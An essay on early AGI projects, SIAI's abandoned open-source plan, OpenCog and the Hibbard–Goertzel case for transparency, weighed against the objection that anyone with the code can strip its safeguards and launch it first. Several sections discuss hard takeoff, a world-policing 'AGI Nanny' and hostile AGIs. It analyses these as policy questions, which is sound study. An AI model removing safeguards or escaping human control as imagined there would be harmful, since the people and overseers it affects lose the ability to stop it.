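# Open Source and Developer Norms as Safeguards in Early AGI Projects, and the Defector Objection

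## Early AGI projects and the open-source way of working

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Between about 2000 and 2016, a few small groups were trying to build one, and they disagreed over whether to publish their code. Some argued that open code, review by many people and a small community with shared ethics would catch dangerous designs before they did harm. Critics answered that publishing code also helps the defector, a careless or hostile actor who takes the code and ignores the safeguards and norms that came with it. Safeguards here are the parts of a design, training process or release meant to prevent harmful behaviour.

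Early AGI work did not split neatly between enthusiasts who published and people worried about safety who kept their work closed. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later known for warning about careless AGI work, grew out of a plan to open-source an AI architecture. The plan's author dropped the open-source part for practical reasons, but in 2008 the institute still helped fund an open-source AGI project.

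### How an open-source project works

Programmers write software as source code, text that a person can read and edit. Open-source software comes with its source code, under a licence that lets anyone read, run, change and share it. The licence may attach conditions. A "copyleft" licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release their changes on the same terms. In closed development, only a chosen group sees the source code, and many commercial vendors ship only the version that a machine runs.

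A typical project keeps the official version of its code on a public server that records every change, and its members talk on a mailing list. Someone who wants to fix a fault or add a feature edits a private copy and submits the changes. A maintainer, who decides what enters the official version, reviews the changes and accepts them, asks for more work, or rejects them.

An open-source maintainer has no control over other people's copies of the project. A contributor who loses an argument can publish an altered version, called a fork, and develop it independently. This doesn't require the original team's consent because the licence already grants permission, even to people the team has never met.

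### The people, the lists and their vocabulary

Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded SIAI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, according to Timelines' online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Their stated mission was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". SIAI took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013.

Ben Goertzel was building an AGI design at his company, Novamente, with very little money. In a message to one of the mailing lists, Goertzel (2004) explained that the project relied on a small amount of research funding and revenue from narrower AI products, which he thought was a poor way to build a thinking machine. Its nonprofit arm was then trying to raise $80,000. Some of Novamente's code later became the starting point for OpenCog, the open-source project that SIAI helped fund. Bill Hibbard,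 a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also advocated open-source AI.

Much of the argument took place on public mailing lists. The extropians list served transhumanists, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. SL4 opened in February 2000 for discussion of superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. Its name was short for "Shock Level Four", from a scale of how much future technology a person can contemplate calmly. The AGI list was for people with their own AGI designs, including Goertzel.

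Friendly AI, a phrase that recurs on these lists, is Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought would produce such a mind. People around SIAI came to hope for a mathematical proof that the system was safe before anyone switched it on. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) objected that a proof about a real machine holds only under assumptions about physics and the machine's surroundings. He also doubted that anyone could turn an everyday notion such as "safety" into a goal precise enough for a proof.

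The hope for proof was urgent largely because of the prospect of a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability too fast for people to respond. In a hard takeoff, a program that understands its own design improves it, becomes a better designer, and improves the design again. Yudkowsky expected ability to rise sharply near human level. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress to that point. This difference matters a lot for open development. If progress is gradual, outsiders can study weak systems and correct the next ones, but in a hard takeoff reviewers have to find the fatal flaw before the first successful run.

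### The plan of 2000

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed to reach smarter-than-human intelligence, which he called the Singularity, through an open-source project and the industry that would grow up around it. His announcement to the extropians list, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (1 January 2000), set 2010 as the target date. He was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, to produce weapons that could wipe out humanity, and he wanted AI to arrive first.

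Under the plan, volunteers and a few paid staff would first write Flare, a new programming language, and Aicore, a core architecture for reasoning. Companies would then add modules for their own fields, starting with tools that help programmers find bugs, and improvements would go back into the shared code. The final stage was a "seed AI", a program that starts below human level and redesigns itself to become more capable.

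Yudkowsky wanted the architecture to be open because he thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget to build. He reasoned that each bright idea uses up staff time in a closed project but attracts more programmers to an open one. He also expected outside users to test and debug the code and suggest better designs. These arguments concern labour and speed. The main text of that chapter does not mention outsiders catching a dangerous design, the argument later advocates would put first.

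Yudkowsky did see open source as a safeguard of a kind against the institute's own board of directors. He described a nightmare in which the seed AI is ready and the directors lose their nerve, or start meddling with the design and demand "unworkable Asimov Laws", after the rules for robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He regarded the AI's goals as an engineering question and did not want a board, a government or even a vote among supporters to settle it. If the institute published its code and most of its accounts and records, engineers facing interference could threaten to leave and fork the project under a new organization. He admitted that leaving would hurt, since the new organization would need at least one major funder, especially if the work required a supercomputer. Still, he thought the possibility would limit how badly a board could damage the project.

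Yudkowsky proposed similar precautions against governments. The project should keep backups in several countries, be ready to move to Australia or China, and be able to switch to anonymous, distributed development if a state banned AI research. These arrangements would also have made it very hard for anyone, including the institute, to withdraw the code. He seems to have pictured only competent and well-meaning engineers using that freedom to keep developing it.

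### What the plan had to say about releasing the architecture

Yudkowsky recognized that AI could be dangerous, and several passages come close to the later objection. The closest is about "crippleware", by which he meant inferior partial versions. He held back details of Flare because he feared that somebody would release a crippled version of the language. He was not worried about crippled AIs, because anyone bright enough to implement part of Aicore without his help, he wrote, "is bright enough to do their own navigation", meaning choosing between possible futures. Even if he was right, this covers only people who build a system from published ideas. Someone who downloads finished code needs no comparable talent, and the plan would eventually have put finished code on a public server.

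In another passage, he warned that a late stage, in which AI has spread through all software, "could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology". He declined to go into detail, saying that publicly describing every way things could go wrong does not necessarily help. One worry he named was that productivity would jump fast enough to cause mass unemployment. He saw no need to hasten that stage, but he also opposed trying to hold it back, because he believed that attempts to suppress a technology only do more damage.

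Yudkowsky also wanted protection inside the program. By the third major version of Aicore, when runaway improvement would be a real possibility, the goal system was to contain almost all the precautions he would want in a real AI. The chapter does not discuss what happens if a user deletes these precautions. For modules the project might have to develop overseas, he proposed digital signatures on the versions the institute approved as safe. A signature lets a careful user confirm that a download is genuine, but it does not stop another user from running an unsigned version.

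The oddest gap in the plan is that its chapters on open-sourcing, licences and forks do not apply a rule from its own appendix. Among his general rules for influencing the future is that a planner dealing with a large group of people should assume at least one will take the undesirable action. Applied to a public code release, that rule is most of the defector objection. The chapters treat a fork as a nuisance when a company splits the standard and as a protection when a board interferes.

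### Why Yudkowsky gave up open source

Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete on 1 September 2000, according to Timelines, little more than a month after SIAI's founding. By April 2001, a notice at the top of the document stated that the institute did not currently plan to use an open-source method and that a private research team would design the seed AI. He attributed the change mainly to a better understanding of the problem, which might let a team succeed with fewer resources than he had thought. If the problem proved harder than expected, the old strategy "would still be a valid fallback plan". This suggests that he did not believe at the time that publishing the code would be disastrous.

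People on the lists kept raising the idea. In April 2001 a poster who signed as Arctic Fox (2001) sent readers to the SL4 archives for recent discussion of an open-source seed AI. That July a correspondent asked Yudkowsky why SIAI had no project on SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source software, when so many programmers there took an interest in AI. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, replied that he used to plan that way, until reading Eric Raymond, a programmer and the best-known writer on open-source methods, persuaded him that general AI was the wrong sort of project. (The plan of 2000 had already quoted Raymond at some length.)

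He gave three reasons. First, open source works best when people already understand what they are building. Linux followed earlier versions of the Unix operating system, but nobody had a general intelligence to imitate. Second, volunteers gather around impressive working code, and an AI might need a great deal of code before it could do anything. Third, open source suits loosely coordinated contributors, while an AI in its early phases would probably need a very tightly knit team.

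The correspondent disagreed, suggesting that a nearly finished high-level design would be enough because the team could then keep dividing the work into smaller pieces. In a second message the same day, Yudkowsky answered that coding a mind was likely to be more complicated. He said a volunteer could write any part with a clean boundary, though as a member of a closed-source project. The rest would require continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team.

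Neither message mentions misuse. Both are short replies to a question about productivity, so he may have considered misuse without mentioning it. But he was already familiar with the dangers of AI, having released the full version of *Creating Friendly AI* only a month before, and he still explained keeping the code closed in terms of how to get it written.

The institute did not object to openness itself. Yudkowsky said in July that SIAI might still open-source its tools, and SourceForge's *Flare Programming Language* (2001) shows that Flare was registered there eight days later. The Singularity Institute (2001) gave Flare an open-source licence adapted from Python's and put the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin in charge, answerable only to the institute's board. It cancelled the project in 2003.

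### OpenCog

SIAI's second open-source project, OpenCog, was much closer to AGI. Goertzel became the institute's director of research in 2007. The following year, SIAI made a grant to start the project, and Novamente donated a large body of code and designs from 2001 to 2007. Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software, supported eleven interns on OpenCog that summer, according to Timelines.

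OpenCog's developers treated openness as a rule of conduct, separate from the licence. In October 2008, David Hart asked colleagues to send further replies in a technical discussion only to the developers' list. Vepstas (2008), in *Re: staging and main*, refused to move the conversation to what he called a private list: "this is an open-source project, lets conduct it in an open way!" The quarrel was small, but it shows how a developer norm works in daily use. One member complains in front of the others, and the complaint influences only people who care what the group thinks.

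The partnership with SIAI did not last. It began under executive director Tyler Emerson, who left in early 2009 and was succeeded by Michael Vassar. Goertzel recalled that the relationship "diminished substantially" with that change, and that SIAI then decided OpenCog was no longer within its focus. He said he eventually gave up his title because he was not directing any SIAI research. He remained an adviser and called these events ordinary for a small start-up organisation. Nothing in his account suggests a dispute over publishing the code.

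The 2010 dispute around OpenCog was about whether anyone should build AGI without a proof of Friendliness. Readers influenced by SIAI filled the comments on Goertzel's blog, and some told him they hoped his project would fail so that it would not kill everybody. Goertzel rejected the premise. He worried much less about a hard takeoff than about "nasty humans" getting hold of early AGIs and using them to cause destruction on a huge scale, and he intended to keep developing OpenCog in the open.

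## The case that open development makes AGI safer

When the Singularity Institute announced OpenCog, it had to explain why an organisation worried about dangerous AI was paying for public code. Its emailed newsletter, the *February 2008 Update*, said that early OpenCog software would fall far short of AGI, so the deeper ethical questions would arise in practice only later. It cited Bill Hibbard's view that a broad community of AI developers can provide a level of oversight that a small, insular team can't. It also acknowledged "obvious risks" as the software became more intelligent.

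Hibbard presented his paper the following month at a workshop after the first AGI conference in Memphis. Goertzel and Joel Pitt, an engineer hired for the first OpenCog release, added more arguments in 2012. Together these arguments make up most of the case. They rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### Designers as agents of humanity

Hibbard started from distrust of powerful organisations. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) disputed the institute's expectation that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get Friendliness right. He replied that researchers would not choose an AI's goals. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers, which only wealthy organisations could own. He argued that a corporation would build its AI to pursue profit, and a government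 would build one to pursue political and military power. A well-meaning researcher with a breakthrough would publish it, sell it, or lose it to the state, as he said had happened with cryptography research in the 1970s. At the time, he proposed a public movement strong enough to force regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development, and did not mention open-source code.

*Open Source AI* (Hibbard, 2008) bases its argument on the idea of an agent, someone who makes decisions on behalf of others, such as an elected official or a company director. Agents can serve themselves at the expense of the people they represent, and an essential protection is to let those people see what the agent is doing. Hibbard claimed that whoever designs or finances superhuman AI is an agent for all of humanity, "whether they like it or not", because the results will affect everybody deeply. He thought such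 machines would do every job more efficiently than people, enriching their owners and leaving everyone else with no way to earn a living. He also feared that AI would let a small group rule the rest as dictators. With so much wealth and power at stake, even designers who accepted their duty would be intensely tempted to betray it. He therefore wanted law and public opinion to treat them as humanity's agents and to demand transparency from them, including an open-source design.

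Most of this argument is ordinary political reasoning that doesn't depend on any particular view of how AI works. The last step is weak, because AI designers could show their code to inspectors without publishing it, just as shareholders check on directors through auditors who see the company's private books. The agency that Hibbard wanted in 2003 might have done these inspections.

Hibbard gave a partial answer in a later paper, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He warned that AI's complexity invites regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and he wanted an informed public to guard against that. He also cited Volkswagen, where trade secrecy let the company misrepresent what its emissions software did. The example only partly supports his case, because the engineers who exposed the cheating measured exhaust from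 cars on the road and did not need the source code.

Hibbard also had a political reason for openness. He expected a hard public fight over AI and thought open designs would encourage cooperation, since people would know that experts they trusted had a part in the decisions. He found SIAI's position puzzling because Yudkowsky wanted strict constraints on AI design but, as Hibbard read him, had only contempt for politics. Hibbard didn't see who would enforce the constraints if not governments, and he asked whether the institute meant to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments could react.

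Despite this quarrel, the institute gave Hibbard its prize for the best AGI safety paper at a 2012 conference, and he became a research associate there the same month, according to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his running list of his writings.

### Review by as many people as possible

Hibbard's second argument concerns honest mistakes. It begins with a 2006 dispute between Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Legg had produced a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to prove only that the AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed. Hibbard argued that the two questions could not be separated. An AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, so a guarantee about its intentions needs a guarantee about what it can achieve.

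That reasoning is rather hasty, since someone reading a chess program's code can establish that it always tries to win without proving that it will. But Hibbard's case for review holds whether or not a guarantee is available. If none is, the next best approach is for as many intelligent people as possible to examine the design for flaws, and anyone can study an open one. If a guarantee is available, somebody still has to check it. Mathematicians often make errors in proposed proofs, and he thought open publication was the best way to find them. A correct proof also covers only systems that meet its conditions, and with open code a large community can check whether the actual program does.

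Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, aimed to make a good outcome more likely, a smaller task than proving that an AGI would be Friendly. They did not expect such a proof because Friendliness is hard to define, a problem Goertzel had raised in 2010, and because they thought a proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. They counted outside criticism among the benefits of working in the open.

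Here they relied on Linus's law, which Eric Raymond named after Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux. It says that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," meaning that somebody will find each bug easy. Raymond argued that the person who notices a fault is often not the person who understands it, so a project benefits from having plenty of both. The law is a maxim drawn from experience with ordinary software, and researchers have since tested it.

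Goertzel and Pitt thought the benefit applied to the design as well as the code. They wrote that programmers on a closed project rarely get as much criticism as those with a public codebase, and that outside theorists cannot find a specific flaw in a design they have never seen. They added that having a convincing theory of Friendliness is different from having a program that conforms to it, which is close to Hibbard's point about checking the program against the proof. No AGI existed to review, so they gave no example of reviewers catching a dangerous design and relied on evidence from other software.

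Four years later, *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues, 2016) described how experimental AI systems had already found ways to reach their goals that broke their designers' unstated assumptions. Outside review is well suited to finding such faults, since a designer may not notice an assumption that an outsider would question. The article proposed that computer scientists everywhere search for these weaknesses and suggest fixes, as the Linux community does with holes in its operating system.

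The article also argued that no company or government laboratory can match the range of cultures and expertise in a large open project, and that this range tends to produce a sturdier system that copes better with complicated situations. The benefit goes beyond finding errors, because a uniform team could build a machine that works exactly as the team intended and still neglects something that matters a great deal to other people.

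### Distrust of a secret elite

The obvious alternative to publishing is to hand the work to a carefully chosen group. Goertzel and Pitt were sceptical of any self-appointed elite that claims to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They also warned that someone might subvert the group's leaders, an outside party might take the project by force, or a member might defect for power or reward, or because of a quarrel inside the group. They said history is full of such cases, though they named none, and that nobody should take a group's confidence in its own immunity very seriously.

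Hibbard made the point more bluntly in 2016. An essay against open AI had contrasted a responsible "Dr. Good" with "Dr. Evil" and "Dr. Amoral", and he asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good really was good.

This argument makes the comparison between open and closed development fairer, but it doesn't identify a benefit of openness. Secrecy protects the world from a defector only while the secret holds and the people inside stay honest, and a thief leaves with a system that few outsiders have ever checked. Still, a closed project might leak, while an open one has already given its code to everybody. A theft may also put the system in the hands of a single group. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how often it fails and how soon, and Goertzel and Pitt did not estimate either.

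They called their preference for openness intuitive, declined to argue for it rigorously, and acknowledged qualitative arguments on the other side. They named the risk that terrorists or other malevolent people would fork an open AGI project and create something terribly destructive, although they suspected that such groups mostly lack the engineering skill. They thought it was impossible to weigh that risk rigorously against the benefits because doing so involved too many assumptions. They concluded that neither open nor closed development was a panacea, and they raised the possibility of an arrangement between the two only as a question.

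Hibbard went further, writing that preventing corruption *will require* transparency and that transparency includes an open-source design, so by his account no closed project can be trustworthy.

### Developers with shared ideals

These arguments sometimes come with the stronger claim that AGI developers are few, know one another and share enough of an ethical outlook to recognise a dangerous design and stop it. Neither *Open Source AI* nor *Nine Ways* makes that claim explicitly, but both contain parts of it.

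Part of the case rests on Hibbard's own experience. In 1989 he released Vis5D, which he described as the first open-source system for three-dimensional visualisation, and he later published two more. He reported that none of his fears about opening the code came true, and that the generosity of users and developers constantly surprised him. The mailing lists had occasional foolishness but never a flame war, while the community around a proprietary system in his own department suffered from mistrust and technical problems. He called his experience anecdotal, though it was strong enough to change his general political attitudes. It is decent evidence that open projects can be pleasant and cooperative, but much weaker evidence about misuse, since a hostile person had little to gain from visualisation software.

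Goertzel (2016), in *Transparent AGI*, argued that large companies cannot buy everybody. He was answering people who thought big companies would inevitably dominate AGI by buying any small group that made progress. Some developers are already rich, such as the founders of OpenAI, and others are "crazy / idealistic", such as his colleagues at OpenCog. If he was right, idealism keeps an open project alive and independent. It doesn't follow that idealists are good at spotting dangerous designs, and he did not claim that they are. In the same post he disclaimed any "knockout argument" for open AGI.

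Goertzel's first example, OpenAI, no longer supports his case well because it has since kept its leading models closed. He had cautioned, on a web page collecting arguments for open AI, that OpenAI was starting with open-source development but had not committed to it for the long term.

The community was close-knit. In an interview with Dambrot (2011), *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, Goertzel said that he could in principle build AGI with five or ten people locked in a basement, but that OpenCog was recruiting programmers around the world. He described his AGI work and the transhumanist movement as "one big social and intellectual network". He was also organising a transhumanist conference with the colleague who ran the Hong Kong laboratory where OpenCog controlled video-game characters. Goertzel valued these connections for the funding,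 staff and ideas they brought, but did not present them as a safeguard.

Goertzel and colleagues gave the fullest statement of a link between community and safety in their 2016 article. They predicted that when researchers everywhere study, correct and improve each other's code, a sense of community is likely to emerge, along with more concern for mutual benefit. On this account, developers don't need shared ethics at the start, because they develop them by reviewing code together.

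For such a community to catch a bad design, its members would have to notice the danger, agree that it was one, and have some way to act. OpenCog's admission rules suggest how far one project had got toward meeting these conditions. In the October 2008 mailing-list thread *joining opencog-dev*, David Hart explained that applicants had to submit patches and interact constructively with the team before they could change its code directly. These requirements tested competence and manners but did not mention ethics or views on AI risk. Hart added that anyone could make a public working branch of OpenCog without joining.

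A close community is also in some tension with Linus's law. Review improves with large numbers of strangers who have different habits of thought, but shared ethics and informal pressure work best in a group small enough for people to know each other. If a project attracts thousands of reviewers, its developers will find it harder to know what those reviewers believe.

### What Goertzel and Pitt asked of a community

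One of Goertzel and Pitt's nine recommendations was to create agreement on values, which they did not assume already existed, so that developers would have something reasonable to put in an AGI's goal system. They used the term "coherent blended volition" for a set of values that combines the essential elements of people's conflicting views into a workable whole, rather than averaging them. Everyone taking part has to agree that the result preserves enough of what they care about.

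Goertzel and Pitt thought the internet of 2012 was poorly suited to this because people gathered with others who shared their narrow interests, squeezed arguments into 140-character messages, and used search engines that showed them a comfortable picture of the world. They took as their model a method that mediators had used during South Africa's peaceful transition from apartheid, in which people with opposing views explore possible futures together in great detail. This builds personal bonds and pulls people away from abstract slogans. Goertzel and Pitt also recommended mailing lists where a careful moderator keeps discussion civil by censoring people who resort to insults.

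The proposal was partly a reply to Yudkowsky, who had suggested that a highly intelligent program work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Goertzel and Pitt preferred that people work this out among themselves, with better software to help them talk. The community they had in mind therefore extended well beyond the programmers of one project, and its main task, separate from checking code for faults, was to choose an AGI's values. They admitted that building the software in time for the first powerful AGIs would be a significant challenge.

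Another recommendation was that AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics advance together, ideally slowly enough for researchers to study each new system, revise their ideas about ethics, and change the next design accordingly. To slow progress, they considered an "AGI Nanny", an AI with at least human-level intelligence and the power to police the world, whose goal would be to prevent anyone from building more advanced AGI too early. They acknowledged that nobody knew how such a machine could come to power ethically, and that it might behave unpredictably.

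They then imagined one team trying to build the Nanny while another rushed to launch a rapidly self-improving AGI, each working from its own fork of the same codebase. This is a striking example for advocates of open development to choose, because the licence gives the cautious team no way to slow down a team that is in more of a hurry, even if that team isn't malicious.

Their last recommendation was to develop advanced AGI sooner. They reasoned that the same ideas would produce slower progress on the computers of 2012 than on those of 2022 or 2032, so an early start would leave more time for ethics to keep up. But they also said that neither funders nor individual researchers were paying much attention to AGI ethics, and the extra time would help only if people used it.

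### The petition of 2016

The March 2016 article accompanied a petition based on these arguments. Hibbard conceived the petition with Goertzel and Nick Baladis, an MIT student. Colleagues at iCog Labs, an Addis Ababa technology firm that contributed to OpenCog, put it online. Hibbard, Baladis and colleagues asked people to sign if they agreed that advanced AI should be "developed and deployed in a transparent and open way". They presented this as the best option for humanity given what was known at the time.

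Hibbard's position hardened within a few months. In *AI Development Should Be More Transparent*, Hibbard (2015) accepted that companies have valid reasons to keep secrets and looked for a balance between their interests and the public's. After the petition appeared, he said he wanted overwhelming public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects, and a world where the best developers do not want to work on them. This developer norm is meant to deprive secret projects of talent, and it could work without any law if enough of the best developers followed it.

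The petition's supporters wanted transparency about both what AI is used for and how it works. Several of their reasons concern only transparency about use. Hibbard's greatest fear about AI was social manipulation, in which companies use conversational AI to slip persuasion into ordinary talk and create subtle peer pressure. People can resist this if they know a company is doing it. Goertzel and colleagues likewise hoped that publicity about military AI would generate pressure for treaties, and that the public would restrain developers who took risks because they were losing a race.

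Other reasons do call for open technology. The article argued that people in poorer countries could adapt an open system to local needs without waiting for an owner to find a profitable way to sell it there. It also argued that people would fear AI less if they could find out how it worked.

Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, was sympathetic to the campaign but objected to joining the two kinds. On 15 March, she wrote to its mailing list in the thread *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016), thanking Hibbard and calling transparency about the uses and workings of AI very important. But she thought open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous, particularly if the code was buggy and laypeople ran it, or if nobody had safeguarded it against bad actors. She also quoted an OpenAI researcher saying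 that the company was not obliged to share everything.

Her distinction considerably weakens the case for full openness. Hibbard's accountability argument can succeed if companies disclose what their systems do and let competent outsiders check. Only the strongest form of the review argument requires publishing the complete code, which is also the form of openness a defector can use.

### Where Hibbard and Goertzel went from there

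Hibbard continued to campaign for transparency. His list of writings includes a May 2023 article on transparency for AI on the internet, which The New York Times and The Guardian both rejected. In June 2025 he noted briefly that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was advocating AI transparency. Anthropic does not release its main models for download, so this was the kind of transparency Krakovna had supported.

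Goertzel still argues for open development, and for speed. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on training more powerful models, he argued in *Don't Shut Down AI Development* (2023) for opening development up instead. He has also become more hostile to the idea of proving an AGI safe. In 2010 he doubted that anyone could do it. In May 2024 he went further, responding to a paper on guaranteed-safe AI with a post in his newsletter, *Eurykosmotron*, titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". In October 2025 he replied to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accusing them in his title of getting AGI "all wrong".

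Goertzel now leads the OpenCog Foundation, the SingularityNET Foundation and the company TrueAGI, according to Info-Tech, a research firm that interviewed him for its podcast. The current version of his system, OpenCog Hyperon, is a rewrite that is also open source. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira introduced a debate with him as the case for "decentralized acceleration", which combines faster progress with widely distributed control. Goertzel also recommended haste in 2012, but partly because computers were then slow enough that ethical theory had a chance to keep up. That reason has steadily weakened as hardware has become faster.

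## The objection that anyone can copy the code and remove the safeguards

Goertzel wanted AGI to be open and to arrive soon. His critics thought that if the code were open, he would lose control over the pace of development, because the least careful person with a copy would set it.

### From reading the code to running it

Critics start from the fact that anyone who has enough of a program to inspect it properly can usually run it too. Once a team publishes its AGI's code, everyone with a copy and a suitable computer can decide for themselves whether it has enough safeguards to switch on, a decision that only the team could make before. They can also delete any safeguard they find inconvenient, because it is just another part of the code.

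Safeguards also take time. A careful team tests its system, limits what it can access, and revises the design when a test goes badly. Someone who skips these steps can download the team's code and launch it immediately, before the team is ready. How much this matters depends on takeoff speed and on how much computing power a launch needs. If the first AGI soon became too powerful to oppose, a safer version finished a year later would not help.

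A critic can accept Linus's law and still make this objection. Outside reviewers may find every flaw in the design, but someone can launch the system before they finish, or read their report and launch it anyway. An optimist who thinks the reviewers are too cautious could do this without any malice.

### An early case: Eurisko

The worry came up over a program called Eurisko in 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had just founded. Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko in the early 1980s to discover new rules of thumb, including rules for improving itself. It designed the fleets that won the American championship of a space-combat game in 1981 and 1982. Lenat never released the source code, and *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) proposed that the site's programmers write an open-source version. The post complained that nobody had reproduced Lenat's results, so Eurisko could have been another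 Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people nearby. This is a good scientific reason to publish, since outsiders need to run a program to check claims about it.

Yudkowsky replied that this was "a road that does not lead to Friendly AI, only to AGI", and that he was glad the source code was not public. In 2001 he had said that keeping code closed was about getting the work done, but now he was defending another researcher's secrecy for the sake of the human species. He believed that Friendly AI needed a precise theory of the mind that was modifying itself, whereas Eurisko haphazardly combined whatever worked.

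Someone asked whether he was really afraid that AI was so easy. One reply was that any self-modifying program even slightly more impressive than its predecessors had a noticeable chance of causing disaster. That standard would rule out publishing almost any new work in the area. Another commenter described how modest the state of the art was, citing a well-regarded 2005 paper that tested its learning algorithm on a simulated monkey in a five-by-five playroom.

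A third commenter mocked relying on secrecy as "security by obscurity", which means protecting a system by hiding how it works instead of fixing its weaknesses. According to a later comment, secrecy makes a rogue more likely to outsmart mainstream researchers, and the good people should know as much as the bad ones so that they can answer a hostile AGI with their own. The complaint about obscurity is sound in ordinary computing because a published weakness leads to a repair that every user can install. But an AGI launched by somebody else endangers people who never installed it, and they have nothing to repair. Answering it with a friendly AGI works only if the friendly one already exists and can win.

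The angriest reply in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* described the fear of building smarter software as the danger. The commenter argued that humanity is stuck on one planet with dwindling resources and everybody within weapon range of everybody else, and that it needs much smarter software to escape. If the best minds are too frightened to build any, the commenter warned, humanity may lose its chance. The defector objection leaves out the harm that holding back a useful system can do. The commenter did not estimate how large that harm might be.

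Nobody seems to have been close to a working copy of Eurisko. One reader spent half an hour with Lenat's papers and couldn't make out even the program's main loop, which suggests that publishing a description helps a defector far less than publishing finished code. People found the source code in 2023, but by then it was mainly of historical interest.

### The exchange of December 2010

Two LessWrong commenters argued the question at greater length in December 2010. The critic wrote that open-source AGI would be "a disastrously bad thing". People who could check the code could also launch it, perhaps after changing the AGI's goals to suit themselves, "and the hastiest party's AGI wins." This objection is narrower than the one to Eurisko because it concerns an AGI nearly ready for launch. The critic preferred that trustworthy people study the code in a controlled environment and leave without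 a copy, but considered even that risky because news that a project had an AGI would attract spies and attackers.

The defender answered that sharing code would even out power. There would be a race either way, but sharing made it less likely that any party would get far ahead. The defender wanted to avoid a disreputable organisation using machine intelligence to gain a long-lasting advantage, but still thought patented AI with secret source code on somebody's server was a reasonably probable outcome. Apart from the patents, most of the leading models reach the public this way in 2026.

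The critic replied that sharing would have this benefit only if four things were true, and gave each a probability:

- AGIs never reach a point where they improve explosively, or "foom" (0.4).
- Enforcement of code sharing is good enough to stop bad organisations from adding secret improvements to the open code (0.2).
- Competing AGIs remain in a stable balance of power at every stage of their development (0.05).
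- Nobody can make an AGI more powerful by accepting less stable goals (0.5).

If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four are true is the product of these numbers, 0.002, or one in 500. The critic did not multiply them, and independence is doubtful. A balance of power is much easier to keep when no AGI improves explosively, nobody has secret improvements, and nobody gains by neglecting an AGI's goals. If the balance has an even chance of surviving in such a world, and the other three conditions are independent, the joint probability is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.02, ten times higher. It can't exceed 0.05, the probability of the least likely condition, however the conditions are related. On the critic's own figures, openness is therefore a bad bet.

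The figures were guesses, though, and the critic made no similar list for closed development. A closed team has to be honest, keep its secret, stay ahead of its rivals and get the design right. If each condition has an even chance of being met, and they are again treated as independent, the chance of meeting all four is about 6%. Almost any plan looks hopeless when it is divided into enough conditions, so a low probability means little without a corresponding figure for the alternative.

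The defender disagreed with most of the analysis, but fully expected some organisations to keep their source code secret, and asked how the critic could put the probability of that as low as 0.8. They were therefore more pessimistic than the critic about enforcing code sharing, and must have thought that openness could help even without enforcement. The defender also allowed that someone might win the race. In that case they wanted the best possible preparation, which they thought a closed team asking for everyone's trust did not provide.

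The defender based much of this argument on the software industry, where many of the worst abuses seemed to come from proprietary vendors. If an open-source project behaves unethically, people can fork it and make an ethical version, while users of a closed project often have to accept what the vendor gives them. The defender's example was LibreOffice, whose developers had recently forked an office suite because they feared what its new custodian, Oracle, would do to customers.

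The critic gave two answers. First, organisations inclined to abuse people don't publish their code, so the good record of open source may only reflect who chooses it. Second, a fork gives people good software to use but doesn't stop others from running bad software. Switching to LibreOffice solved the problem for Oracle's customers because the program that put them at risk was on their own computers. Switching software wouldn't protect anyone from an AGI that a stranger is running.

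The defender argued that good software is a kind of defence even then, because having a better mind on your side helps you anticipate attacks and prepare for them. People with no AGI of their own, facing a company whose code is secret, are in the defender's view "probably pretty screwed". The argument is reasonable if defence is about as easy as attack and the defenders have time to organise. The critic, who gave a stable balance of power a 5% chance, assumed these conditions probably wouldn't hold, and neither commenter offered evidence on whether they would.

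### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Five years later, the founders of OpenAI took up the defender's position. Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Elon Musk said they had debated that quite a bit. Altman said that most humans are good and together they contain the bad ones, and he thought many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single, vastly powerful AI with nothing to counteract it.

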